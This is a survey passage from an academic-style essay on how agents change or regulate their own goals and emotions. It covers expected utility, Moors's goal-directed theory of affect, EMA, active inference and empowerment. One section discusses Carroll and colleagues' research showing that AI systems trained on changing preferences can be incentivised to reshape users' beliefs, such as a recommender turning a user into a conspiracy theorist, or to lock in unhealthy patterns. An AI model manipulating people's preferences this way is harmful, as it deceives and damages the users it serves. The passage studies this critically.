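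In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, so she had not failed to do anything her goal required, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. She therefore never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time.

Critics answer with an adapted case in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critics say that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, because she has the goal and is not taking a necessary means to it. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that pressing the button is an exception to the usual requirement to take necessary means. They say it is normally irrational for an agent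 to ensure that she will lack something she needs, but if she lacks the goal itself, she never fails to achieve a goal she still has. The critics reply that means-end irrationality is the failure to take the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when it goes unachieved.

The critics are right about Marian, who violates means-end coherence on the first day. Ronya's case is different if she simply stops having the goal on Monday night, because on the wide-scope reading, giving up a goal is one way to satisfy the requirement. But if she had to take a pill to lose the goal, and knowingly took it while she still intended to eat the cake, she would violate the requirement as Marian does. The timing argument therefore succeeds for an agent that drops a goal, but not for one that arranges to lose a goal it still has.

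Expected-utility theory can be stricter, depending on which utilities the agent uses to evaluate the future. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the agent's present utility function and Vₜ the one that it will have at t. It might maximise either of these:

E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …]
E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

An agent that maximises the first sum normally has reason to preserve its ends, since a later self with other ends would do less to achieve its present ones. An exception is MacIntosh's leader, who serves her present ends by changing them. An agent that maximises the second sum has reason to acquire ends that are very easy to achieve. In 2016 the computer scientist Tom Everitt and three colleagues studied agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. They concluded that this ability is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting and evaluates the future by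 its current utility function.

### Utility over the world and over inner states

The formulas also don't specify what utility depends on. If a fox's utility depends only on whether it has grapes, losing the desire for them doesn't bring it closer to what it values. If its utility depends on an inner state, such as having no unmet wants, it can reach that state by getting the grapes or by changing itself, and it should choose whichever is easier. The second column of the fox's table combines both kinds of utility, since it counts grapes and discomfort.

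Perhaps the fox that pays 1 has a fundamental preference for feeling comfortable, and removes the want as a means to that. On this description, the question of which preferences should count does not arise, because the fundamental one never changes. But the description fits some wants much better than others. Someone with an itch is usually happy to lose the wish to scratch. A father whose daughter is ill would not take a pill that made him indifferent to her illness, even if it would make him feel better, because he wants her to recover.

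### When someone else can change the wants

The same questions arise when one agent serves another and can influence what the other wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual methods of training AI systems to serve human preferences assume that those preferences never change. Their model adds a person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the state of the world. The system's actions can affect both θ and the rest of the world. Each θ has a reward function that evaluates what happens, and the same event can be good according to one function and bad according to another. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no strategy is best according to every reward function the person might come to have.

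In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want always to see them, even if he later stopped believing them. No strategy for the system is best by both his current preferences and those he would have as a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose first that the system uses the second of the two sums, which adds up Bob's rewards as he experiences them at each step. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, but each later one scores 100 because by then he wants it. If there are more than two steps, the best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase its total reward, have a similar incentive because they count each click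 when the user makes it.

If the system instead judges everything by Bob's initial reward function, as in the first sum, it leaves him alone, which seems right. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the system keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a client's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

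Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means to serve a person with changing preferences, including these two. Each either rewards influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. This does not prove that every definition must fail, and they note that people often help friends in acceptable ways without any such theory. But a better definition would probably need more information than their model contains. They show that, with the same states, actions and rewards, Bob's story can be retold so that the influence seems welcome. As with Spohn's brochure and hawkers, the model does not represent whether the change is an improvement.

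## The agent that regulates its emotions

When something goes wrong, a person can try to fix it, care less about it, or change their view of the facts. In her goal-directed theory, the psychologist Agnes Moors explains all three responses by one process, in which the person compares the situation with a goal and selects a response that they expect to close the gap. She argues that the same process also produces the person's feelings.

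### Three ways to close a gap

Köster, Moors and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Reluctance in Adopting Open Access Publishing*, illustrate the theory with someone who works hard on a dinner for a friend, only to hear that the food does not taste good. The cook compares this remark with the goal of being seen as a good cook and detects a discrepancy. That creates a second goal, to reduce the discrepancy, and there are three ways to do it:

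- Assimilation changes the situation. The cook alters the dish until the friend likes it.
- Accommodation changes the goal. The cook stops wanting to be a good cook.
- Immunisation changes the interpretation. The cook decides that the friend has strange taste.

The cook selects the strategy with the highest expected utility, which depends on the value of closing the gap and the expectancy that the strategy will close it. Suppose closing the gap is worth 10, and the cook estimates the chance of success at 0.6 for altering the dish, 0.1 for giving up the goal and 0.3 for blaming the friend's taste. The expected utilities are 6, 1 and 3, so the cook returns to the stove. If the friend has already gone home, the expected utility of altering the dish might fall to 1, which would make blaming the friend's taste the best option. A cook who decides to act compares particular acts, such as adding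 salt or starting again, in the same way. The outcome feeds into a new cycle, and the cycles continue until the gap is closed.

Goals also form a hierarchy, and the value of a lower goal depends on how well it serves the higher ones. If the cook wants to be good at cooking mainly to be liked, and the friend plainly likes the cook anyway, the goal of being good at cooking loses much of its value.

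All three strategies close the gap, but only the first gets the friend a good dinner. As with the fox, whether the other two count as success depends on the standard used to judge them. Immunisation is also a problem because the cook adopts a belief for its usefulness. Even MacIntosh, who defends adopting preferences for that reason, thinks it irrational to adopt beliefs that way. Moors can accept this, since her theory explains what causes behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is rational.

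### Putting numbers on the feelings

Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, a paper that Moors co-wrote, turned the theory into equations. By affect they mean how good or bad an experience feels. Their agent has a target t for some feature of its situation, such as a mark of 10 in an exam, and attaches a value v to reaching it. If the feature now stands at f, the discrepancy D is t − f. For an agent with one goal that is certain of its situation, affect has two parts:

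A_D = v if D = 0, and −v · D if D > 0
A_R = the highest value of p · v among the available actions

Here p is the agent's expectancy that an action will reduce the discrepancy to zero. Total affect is the sum of two parts, the first from detecting a discrepancy and the second from selecting an action.

In the first simulation, the agent's goal is to throw a six, and v is set to 1. In one version, every other result counts as 5 short of the target. The agent's affect is −5 before it can throw, and rises to about −4.83 once it has a die and a one-in-six chance of success. After the throw, its affect is 1 for a six and −5 for anything else. In a graded version, a five falls short by only 1, so affect is higher after a five than after a one.

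In the second simulation, the agent walks along a corridor towards a goal at the far end. Each step has a 0.9 chance of taking it forward and a 0.1 chance of dropping it into a trap. Hilpert and colleagues varied whether getting closer reduced the discrepancy and whether the agent knew about the trap. Their equations give these values for total affect:

| Version | Five steps away | One step away | At the goal | In the trap |
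|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness ignored, trap unknown | −4 | −4 | 2 | −5 |
| Closeness ignored, trap known | −4.41 | −4.10 | 2 | −5 |
| Closeness counts, trap unknown | −4 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| Closeness counts, trap known | −4.41 | −0.10 | 2 | −8 |

An agent that knows about the trap grows more hopeful as fewer dangerous steps remain. If it fails, its affect falls sharply. The fall is larger when closeness to the target counts, because the trap is then further from the target than the starting point is. Hilpert and colleagues call a fall in the first part of affect loss and a fall in the second part disappointment. They obtained both patterns without adding a separate mechanism for anticipation.

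These patterns follow from the equations, so the simulations make the theory's predictions precise without testing them. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to compare the predictions with human data. They chose simple formulas because the theory does not specify any. Their agent does not learn, and its feelings do not carry over from one moment to the next. The discrepancy also dominates total affect, since it can reach 5 or more while expected utility never exceeds 1. Under the theory, a lack of promising actions can cause negative affect, but A_R in the equations never falls below zero, so this lack adds no negative affect in the model.

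The simulated agent does not regulate its emotions either. It has a single action in each state and can't change its goal or reinterpret its situation. If it could change its goal, the equations would make giving up very attractive. An agent five steps from the end could change its target from 5 to 0, and A_D would jump from −5 to 1, as if it had walked the whole way. A fuller model would need something to stop the agent from abandoning every goal it has not yet reached. Higher goals could do this if the agent could not change those too.

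### Coping with a losing game

Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe EMA, an older model whose name stands for "emotion and adaptation". It is based on appraisal theory, in which emotions arise from how people interpret their relation to their surroundings, for example whether an event is desirable and whether they can control it. Marsella and Gratch hold that appraisal itself is always fast and automatic, and that some emotions develop slowly because the interpretation takes time to build.

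Their main example comes from their own laboratory, where a pigeon flew in through a window while they were filming two actors. In 2.6 seconds, one actor appeared to go from surprise to fear, raised her umbrella as if to hit the bird, relaxed, and began to show concern for it. Each response changed her situation or her view of it, which led to a new appraisal.

Coping in EMA can therefore act on the world or on the agent's own mind. Suppose Maria is losing a game. Winning is worth 20 to her, and she puts her chances at 30 per cent. If she feels bad and has little control over the result, she may respond in any of three ways, each of which changes one of the attitudes in the belief, desire and intention logics. Wishful thinking raises her estimate of her chances, distancing lowers the value she places on winning, and resignation removes her intention to win.

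The first two affect her choices in opposite ways. Suppose each changes its number by a fifth, and her distress equals the chance of losing times the value of winning.

| | Chance of winning | Value of winning | Expected value | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before coping | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Wishful thinking | 0.36 | 20 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Distancing | 0.30 | 16 | 4.8 | 11.2 |

Both make her feel better, but wishful thinking gives her more reason to keep playing and distancing gives her less. Neither has a place in standard decision theory, where how much an agent wants something has no bearing on how likely it is. When several of these responses suit the situation, EMA picks one at random, whereas the agent in Moors's theory picks the one with the highest expected utility.

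Researchers tested the model on people playing the board game Battleship for money. The opponent was secretly working for the researchers and used a hidden camera to control which shots hit. Of the 101 players whose data they analysed, 48 lost and 53 won. On average, players came to value winning less as they lost and more as they won, as distancing predicts. Players who had cared little about winning at the start showed the reverse pattern. The experiment supports the claim that wants adjust to prospects, at least in people who care about the result. It doesn't show that the players chose to care less, because the adaptive preferences Elster described, which people neither choose nor notice, would produce the same answers.

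Marsella and Gratch recognise that models of this kind are hard to falsify. If several processes interact, a modeller can adjust the assumptions about their interaction until the model fits the timing of any episode. They have no solution, but think that specifying each process in detail is a step towards one. The pigeon example illustrates the difficulty, because they inferred the actor's emotions from her face and posture and do not claim to have reconstructed what she felt.

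### Changing which goal comes first

An agent might also keep all its goals and change only their priority. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built such an agent based on Moors's theory. The agent moves around a nine-square grid that contains a fruit tree and a box of batteries. It starts with six units of energy, and every action uses one. The game ends if the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

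The agent has two parts. Liu and colleagues first trained a controller to act under any weighting of two objectives, achievement (picking fruit) and energy. They then fixed the controller and trained a second network to set the weights afresh at every step. They rewarded this network only for keeping the agent alive. The controller chooses the action a with the highest value of

w₁ · Q₁(a) + w₂ · Q₂(a)

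where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the achievement and energy that the agent can expect after the action. Picking a fruit brings 5 in achievement and costs 1 in energy, while collecting a battery can bring 8 in energy. Counting only these immediate rewards, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give fruit 4.4 and the battery 0.8. Reversing the weights gives them −0.4 and 7.2.

| How the agent sets its priorities | Average steps survived | Average fruits picked |
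|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule based on energy level | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule based on remaining batteries | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

Learned priorities clearly beat fixed ones, but they beat the better hand-written rule by less than half a step. Training an agent directly to survive worked better still. Liu and colleagues attribute this last gap to the controller, which can't produce every useful behaviour. They prove that the gap would disappear if the controller could produce the best strategy.

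The agent put nearly all the weight on fruit mainly when no batteries remained, even though fruit does nothing to keep it alive. This is probably because, when energy has all the weight, the controller tends to ask for help once it has collected the batteries, and asking for help ends the game. Putting weight on fruit keeps the agent busy. It is a simple example of an agent acquiring a preference because of the preference's effects, while its goal of surviving never changes.

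Liu and colleagues call the weights emotional preferences but do not claim to model feelings or bodily responses. Their network has no memory, so a mood can't build up. They tested it only in small artificial worlds, with survival as the only higher goal. Their agent is in a sense the opposite of the one in the corridor, whose affect makes no difference to what it does, but neither model shows an agent using how it feels to decide what to do.

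### Choosing an unpleasant emotion

The agents discussed so far that alter their own minds do so to escape a bad feeling or a discrepancy. Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, distinguish hedonic regulation, in which people seek more positive and less negative emotion, from utilitarian regulation, in which they are concerned with what an emotion will achieve. The two conflict when an unpleasant emotion is useful. Suppose winning an argument is worth 20, and anger raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 but is unpleasant enough to subtract 2. Staying calm is then worth 10, and getting angry is worth 14 − 2 = 12. If anger didn't improve the chance of winning, getting angry would be worth only 8.

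In 2008 the psychologist Maya Tamir and two colleagues tested whether people's preferences follow this pattern. They described confrontational computer games, such as shooting enemies, and non-confrontational ones, such as serving customers in a restaurant. Participants rated how much they would like to do certain activities before playing, such as listening to angry, exciting or neutral music. When they expected a confrontational game, they were more interested in activities that would make them angry, but their interest in exciting activities did not rise in the same way. Anger also improved performance in a confrontational game but not in a non-confrontational one. In 2009 Tamir and Brett Ford reported a similar preference for fear among people preparing to avoid threats.

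Five studies that Tamir and other colleagues published in 2015 make it less likely that participants chose angry music simply because it seemed to suit a violent game. The researchers led people to expect that an emotion would be useful, which increased their motivation to feel it. In some studies, people then felt more of the emotion. In one study, the researchers changed this expectation without participants being aware of it, so a useful emotion need not result from deliberation. The studies extend the original finding to other emotions and methods, but they are not independent replications because they come from the same research group.

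The results count against the view that people regulate emotions only to feel better. EMA's emotion-focused coping doesn't explain them, because it reduces a negative emotion the agent already has. Moors's theory can treat the anger as a lower goal that serves the goal of winning.

### Fast and stubborn emotions

Moors makes the stronger claim that goal-directed processes cause most emotional behaviour. *Flourishing and integrative emotion regulation* quotes her as saying that these processes are the default and that stimulus-driven processes, in which a stimulus triggers a response directly, are the exception. According to *Labels, Rationality, and the Chemistry of the Mind*, she argues that emotional acts can be goal-directed even though they often look too quick and too harmful, because goal-directed thinking can be fast and automatic, and an act that harms one goal may serve a more important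 one. For example, someone who picks a fight with a partner may damage the relationship but protect their status.

Some experimental evidence supports her claim about speed. *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies* found that people tended to fight or flee depending on which brought the better outcome, and to be passive when neither helped. Measurements of the muscles' readiness to act suggested that the goal-directed tendency was present within 450 milliseconds. The timing is tentative, because the result depends on how the researchers matched each hand to a response.

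The appeal to weightier goals works less well for panic. *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* discusses a case from the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in which a tiger escapes at a circus. Two men want to avoid being eaten, and both have learned from a documentary to avoid eye contact and sudden movements. Military training has conditioned one of them not to feel fear, and he walks calmly to the exit. The other panics, stares at the tiger and runs wildly, though this serves no weightier goal. Moors could reply that the frightened man expects running to work, but if we may always adjust a person's expectancies to fit what he does, no behaviour could count against the theory.

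The paper's own explanation is that fear directly strengthens some desires, such as the desire to run, without the man first working out that running is a good means to safety. This resembles Sinhababu's account of how a vivid thought of the needle intensifies Howard's aversion. The man still acts on a desire, but his knowledge no longer controls it.

Fear that persists when a person knows there is no danger raises the same problem. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotional episodes involve decisions, but argues that explaining such fear requires a second mechanism. *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) argues that Moors loses too much by doing without the concept of emotion, and also cites people whom emotion leaves unable to decide. In her *Author Reply* (2026), Moors maintains that goal-directed cycles explain most of what people call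 emotions. Since she already allows for stimulus-driven responses, much of the dispute is about how common they are, which no experiment described here measures.

Tamir's participants had an advantage over the man facing the tiger because they could choose their music before the game began. Her experiments are good evidence that people sometimes prepare a useful emotion, but weaker evidence that they can change one they already feel. The calm man at the circus had dealt with his fear through training long before the tiger appeared, rather than reasoning it away on the spot. A smoker who wants to quit prepares in a similar way by staying out of the bar.

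## The active-inference agent: goals represented as expectations

In Moors's theory, people act to close a gap between their situation and a goal. Active inference, a framework that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, also explains action as closing a gap, but it represents both beliefs and goals as probability distributions. An active-inference fox wants grapes in the sense that it assigns a high probability to ending up with them, and it picks the act whose predicted results come closest to that expectation. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the agent as reversing the usual question by supposing that it has achieved its goals and asking which actions would most probably have led there.

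### Perception and action

The agent has a model P of how hidden states of the world produce observations, and it forms beliefs Q about those states. In perception, it adjusts Q to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

F = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(o, s)]

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, and E_Q is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs. The formula can be rearranged as

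F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Here it measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those it would have if it applied Bayes's rule exactly. The other part, −log P(o), is the observation's surprise in the technical sense, which is higher the less probable the observation is under the model.

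Suppose a fox assigns a probability of 0.7 to the ladder being long enough. It then sees the ladder against the wall, a view it would get with probability 0.9 if the ladder were long enough and 0.3 if it were too short. If the fox keeps its belief at 0.7, F is 0.43. If it raises the belief to 0.875, as Bayes's rule requires, F falls to its lowest possible value, 0.33, which is the surprise of the observation. With only two states, the fox could apply Bayes's rule directly. When the exact calculation is too hard, the agent searches a simpler set of beliefs for the one with the lowest F.

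To choose an act, the agent has to evaluate observations that it has not yet made. It scores each plan π by its expected free energy:

G(π) = D[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + E_Q[H(P(o | s))]

The distribution C represents the agent's preferences. The first term, risk, measures how far the states the agent predicts under the plan are from the states it prefers. The second term, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of switching on a light in the dark, which reduces ambiguity because things then look different. Some versions, including the one in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), also give a plan credit for novelty, meaning how much it would teach the agent about how its world works.

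The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G) and usually carries out the most probable one. Choosing an action is therefore also an inference about what the agent will do.

Active inference explains perception and action with two free energies that are similar in form, so it is only loosely true that it uses one quantity. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls them fundamentally different kinds of function, since variational free energy evaluates beliefs about states and expected free energy evaluates courses of action. Variational free energy is never lower than surprise, while expected free energy is not a bound on surprise, as *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) points out.

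### Why matching is not maximising

Suppose the fox's preferences give grapes a probability of 0.9 and no grapes a probability of 0.1. Ignore the costs of the acts, and assume that the fox can see whether it has the grapes, so that there is no ambiguity. The risk of an act that brings grapes with probability q is then

q · log(q / 0.9) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.1)

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that risk equals expected surprise, measured against the agent's preferences, minus the entropy of the predicted results. Entropy measures how uncertain those results are.

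| Option | Chance of grapes | Expected surprise | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Jump | 0.2 | 1.86 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Fetch the ladder | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Fetch a better ladder | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Accept grapes for certain | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Of its three original acts, the fox picks the ladder, as an expected-utility maximiser would if the acts themselves had no disutility. But given a choice between certain grapes and a ladder that works nine times in ten, the fox would take the ladder, because a 0.9 chance of grapes matches its preferences exactly.

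The difference comes from the entropy term. If the fox minimised only expected surprise, it would be maximising expected utility, with the logarithm of the preferred probability as the utility, and guaranteed grapes would be its best option. Subtracting entropy favours actions with less certain outcomes.

A defender could say that a fox with a preference of 0.9 isn't fully set on grapes, and a keener fox needs a higher number. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues convert rewards into preferences by making C proportional to exp(β · reward), where β is the agent's level of motivation. If grapes are worth 10 and nothing is worth 0, a β of 0.22 gives grapes a preferred probability of 0.9, and a β of 1 gives 0.99995. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best outcome and the agent maximises expected reward, using entropy only to break ties. At any finite β, the fox still prefers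 some gamble to certain grapes, although at a β of 1 that gamble is so likely to yield grapes that the difference would hardly matter.

### Active inference as an account of agency

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, make the much stronger claim that any agent meeting certain physical assumptions minimises expected free energy. They divide the world into external states, the agent's observations, and the states it controls, such as its muscles. They assume that the possible histories are countable and that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of its surroundings determines what it observes and does. They then show that

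−log P(a | h) = the expected free energy of a

where a is a future course of action and h is what the agent has observed and done so far. The more likely an agent is to do something, the lower the expected free energy of doing it.

The result depends on defining the agent's preferences as the probability of each course of events given its history. A smoker who will probably give in tonight therefore counts as preferring to give in, however much he wants to quit. The assumption of precision also removes ambiguity, because the agent's surroundings determine what it observes and so leave no uncertainty about its observations. Someone who builds an agent can reintroduce ambiguity, because they specify its predictions and preferences and can let one state produce several observations.

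Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues also present expected utility and curiosity as parts of expected free energy (G). They divide it into extrinsic value, the average logarithm of the preferred probability of what the agent will observe, and intrinsic value, how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), G is exactly the negative of their sum. In Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues' more general setting, the negative sum is only a lower bound on G. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) explains that expected utility is the special case left when intrinsic value is removed, while intrinsic value alone gives the rule for designing the most informative experiment.

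The main illustration is a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts in the middle and has two moves. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each move spent there and the other costs $1,000, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can find out from a cue in the bottom arm.

| What the agent optimises | First move | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Reads the cue | $1,000 for certain |
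| Expected reward | Picks any location at random, including the middle | $2,000, $1,000 or $0 with equal chances if it leaves the middle, and less on average if it stays |
| Expected reward plus information gain | Reads the cue or tries an arm | $2,000, $1,000 or $0 with equal chances |

This comparison is unfair to expected utility, because the reward maximiser considers only its next move. If it worked backwards from its last move, as Thoma's tenant did, it would see that reading the cue is worth $1,000. Trying an arm leads to $2,000 or nothing, so it is also worth $1,000 on average, while staying in the middle is worth nothing. A maximiser that plans ahead therefore seeks information as a means to reward. It is indifferent between the cue and the gamble, but would read the cue if losing $1,000 lowered its utility more than winning $1,000 raised it.

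Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward maximiser would behave the same way if it were charged $1 for staying in the middle and the loss were counted as $1,001. They object that such adjustments are arbitrary and become impractical in complex environments, where $1,001 and $1,005 might lead to different behaviour. This is a fair point about engineering, but it gives no reason to think that people who read the cue are minimising expected free energy.

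Standard active inference also has difficulty looking ahead, because its "policies" are fixed sequences of actions rather than strategies that respond to observations. The policies "cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each end in the losing arm half the time, though an agent that had read the cue would never go there. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* notes that expected free energy in this form does not represent choices that depend on later observations.

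Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that the standard method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, a newer version, works out what the agent would do after each possible observation and maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results require unlimited β, exact inference, and an agent that knows how its actions change the world.

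### Classifying agency in AI systems

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using the framework to classify the agency of AI systems. They think the usual criteria, autonomy and goal-directedness, are too simple. A robot may navigate by itself, for instance, yet rely on people to set its goals. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, they require three things of an agent:

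- Intentionality: it acts on its own beliefs, desires or plans.
- Rationality: its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
- Explainability: an observer can explain its actions as caused by its mental states and that understanding.

They argue that active-inference agents meet all three criteria. The agent's beliefs about hidden states and its preferred observations give it intentionality, and choosing plans by expected free energy makes it rational. Because these parts are explicit, an observer can trace an action back through them. The proposal borrows a method from psychiatry, in which researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's symptoms and look for the parameters that explain them.

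In their simulation, one top arm of a small T-maze holds cheese and the other gives a shock. Both arms are traps, so an agent that enters one keeps getting the same result. They measured empowerment, the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

Empowerment = max I(A; O), over all ways of choosing the action A

If several actions lead to the same observations, they count as one.

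| Situation | Distinct actions | Empowerment | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| In either arm | 1 | 0 bits | Low |
| After reading the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High |

At the start, going left and going right are equivalent because each offers the same chance of cheese or a shock. After reading the cue, the agent can predict a different observation from each of its three actions. Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty also gains empowerment, even though empowerment is not its goal.

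They also conclude that only external constraints can govern an agent with no empowerment, that an agent with intermediate empowerment also responds to attempts to shape its preferences, and that a highly empowered agent requires social or normative influence that engages its own model of the world.

The simulation doesn't support these conclusions. A single move takes the same agent from intermediate to low or high agency, so the score describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent. The formula also contains no preferences, so a system that wanted nothing could score as highly as one that wanted cheese, even though intentionality requires desires. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that includes preferences, but it always gives an agent that loves cheese a score of zero, because there is only ever one thing the agent would do.

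The score also depends on the modeller's description. Wilson and colleagues found that empowerment is at its maximum from the start in a standard software version of the maze with 24 possible observations. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and did not test an existing AI system or compare ways of controlling one. Their three criteria may still be useful, but they do not yet have a way to measure any of them.

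### Does the agent still have desires?

If a goal is an expectation, it is unclear whether the agent wants anything. People leave dark rooms because they want things elsewhere, but critics ask why an agent that aims only to predict its observations wouldn't find a dark room and stay there, since its prediction of darkness would always be right.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the answer depends on which of two theories is meant. On the older theory, which they call optimistic, the agent stubbornly predicts that it has a full stomach. When it gets hungry in the dark room, it can make the prediction come true only by leaving to eat.

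The philosopher Colin Klein found a problem with representing goals as expectations. The predictions that drive action must resist evidence. Otherwise, an agent that had gone a long time without water would stop predicting that it drinks when thirsty. Yet if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it should stop predicting that it will drink that water. Rules for when to revise such predictions would need endless exceptions, whereas an agent with separate desires can simply stop wanting the water.

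The newer theory uses expected free energy, and Junker and colleagues think it does contain desires. Its agents store their beliefs about how the world works separately from the outcomes they prefer. An agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue when it explores will come to expect blue and still prefer red. The agent's preference guides its choices but doesn't change with the evidence, so it has the direction of fit of a desire. Similarly, the fox can predict that a jump will succeed with probability 0.2 while its preference for grapes stays at 0.9.

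Supporters of active inference often describe preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature just means a probability distribution, and that something is a desire because of its role in producing action. This seems right, and Wilson and colleagues also hold that beliefs and desires remain distinct in the framework.

But the two remain distinct only if the agent revises them by different rules. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues simulated agents that learn their preferences the same way they learn about the world, so they come to prefer whatever they observe most often. When obstacles were more common than the goal, the agents learned to seek obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent ordering at random in an Italian restaurant. It happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it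 likes spaghetti, and always orders it from then on.

A fox that learned this way from jumping would come to prefer getting grapes with probability 0.2. Jumping would then have a risk of 0 and fetching the ladder a risk of 0.58, so the fox would reject the ladder because it yields grapes more often than the fox prefers. Elster's adaptive preferences make people content with what they can get, but this fox would turn down an available option with a better chance of grapes.

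The objection therefore succeeds against theories that explain everything by prediction, but not against models that represent preferences separately and give them their own rule for changing. However, active inference loses much of its claim to be simpler than decision theory if it adopts such a model, because decision theory also separates preferences from predictions.

### Can the model fit any behaviour?

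An observer who treats the fox as an expected-utility maximiser cannot explain a jump, however much the fox values the grapes. An observer who uses active inference can explain all three acts, even without costs, by varying the preferred probability of grapes.

| Preferred probability of grapes | Act with the lowest risk |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.08 | Walk away |
| Between about 0.08 and 0.44 | Jump |
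| Above about 0.44 | Fetch the ladder |

The modeller can also choose how to handle a variable about which the agent has no stated preference. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats the agent as preferring whatever it predicts for that variable, so the variable adds no risk.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. They say that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences, so researchers can use the framework to expose the assumptions of more specific models. Wilson and colleagues go further, saying that an active-inference agent is guaranteed to be rational given its model of the world. If it behaves oddly, they attribute this to its beliefs, preferences or assumptions. This weakens their own classification, because a system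 cannot fail a test of rationality if the tester may always attribute its mistakes to unusual preferences. Piper's charge that utility theory is empty applies here too.

As with utility theory, the best reply is to hold the preferences fixed and see what else they imply. If the fox jumped because its preferred probability of getting grapes is 0.3, it should also turn down grapes offered for certain, since accepting them has a risk of 1.20 and jumping has a risk of 0.03. An observer can test this by making the offer. But an agent that learns its preferences from experience may change them between the two choices.

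Researchers can also compare how well rival models fit people's choices. According to Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, the evidence so far suggests that people do not purely maximise reward, because they also explore and keep their options open. But agents also value information in many other theories, and a far-sighted reward maximiser explores too, so this evidence does little to favour active inference in particular. *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann, 2018) argues more generally that Bayesian explanations of the mind are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives.

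The objection is strongest against the free energy principle, the broader doctrine behind active inference. According to this principle, anything that keeps itself in existence will at least appear to minimise free energy. Junker and colleagues point out that on one reading this is only a way of redescribing things, and it applies to rocks and oil drops as well as to people. Such a description cannot show that a system has goals. Showing that requires checking how the system behaves when its circumstances change.

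## Reading goals from behaviour: causal and predictive tests

Often an observer can judge whether a system has goals only from its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this could be enough, because in his view a system has goals in so far as attributing goals to it helps us predict what it does. He called this the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics or from its design. We can't predict where a fox will go from the state of its neurons, but we can predict that it will go to a ladder if we assume that it wants some grapes and knows that the ladder will help it reach them.

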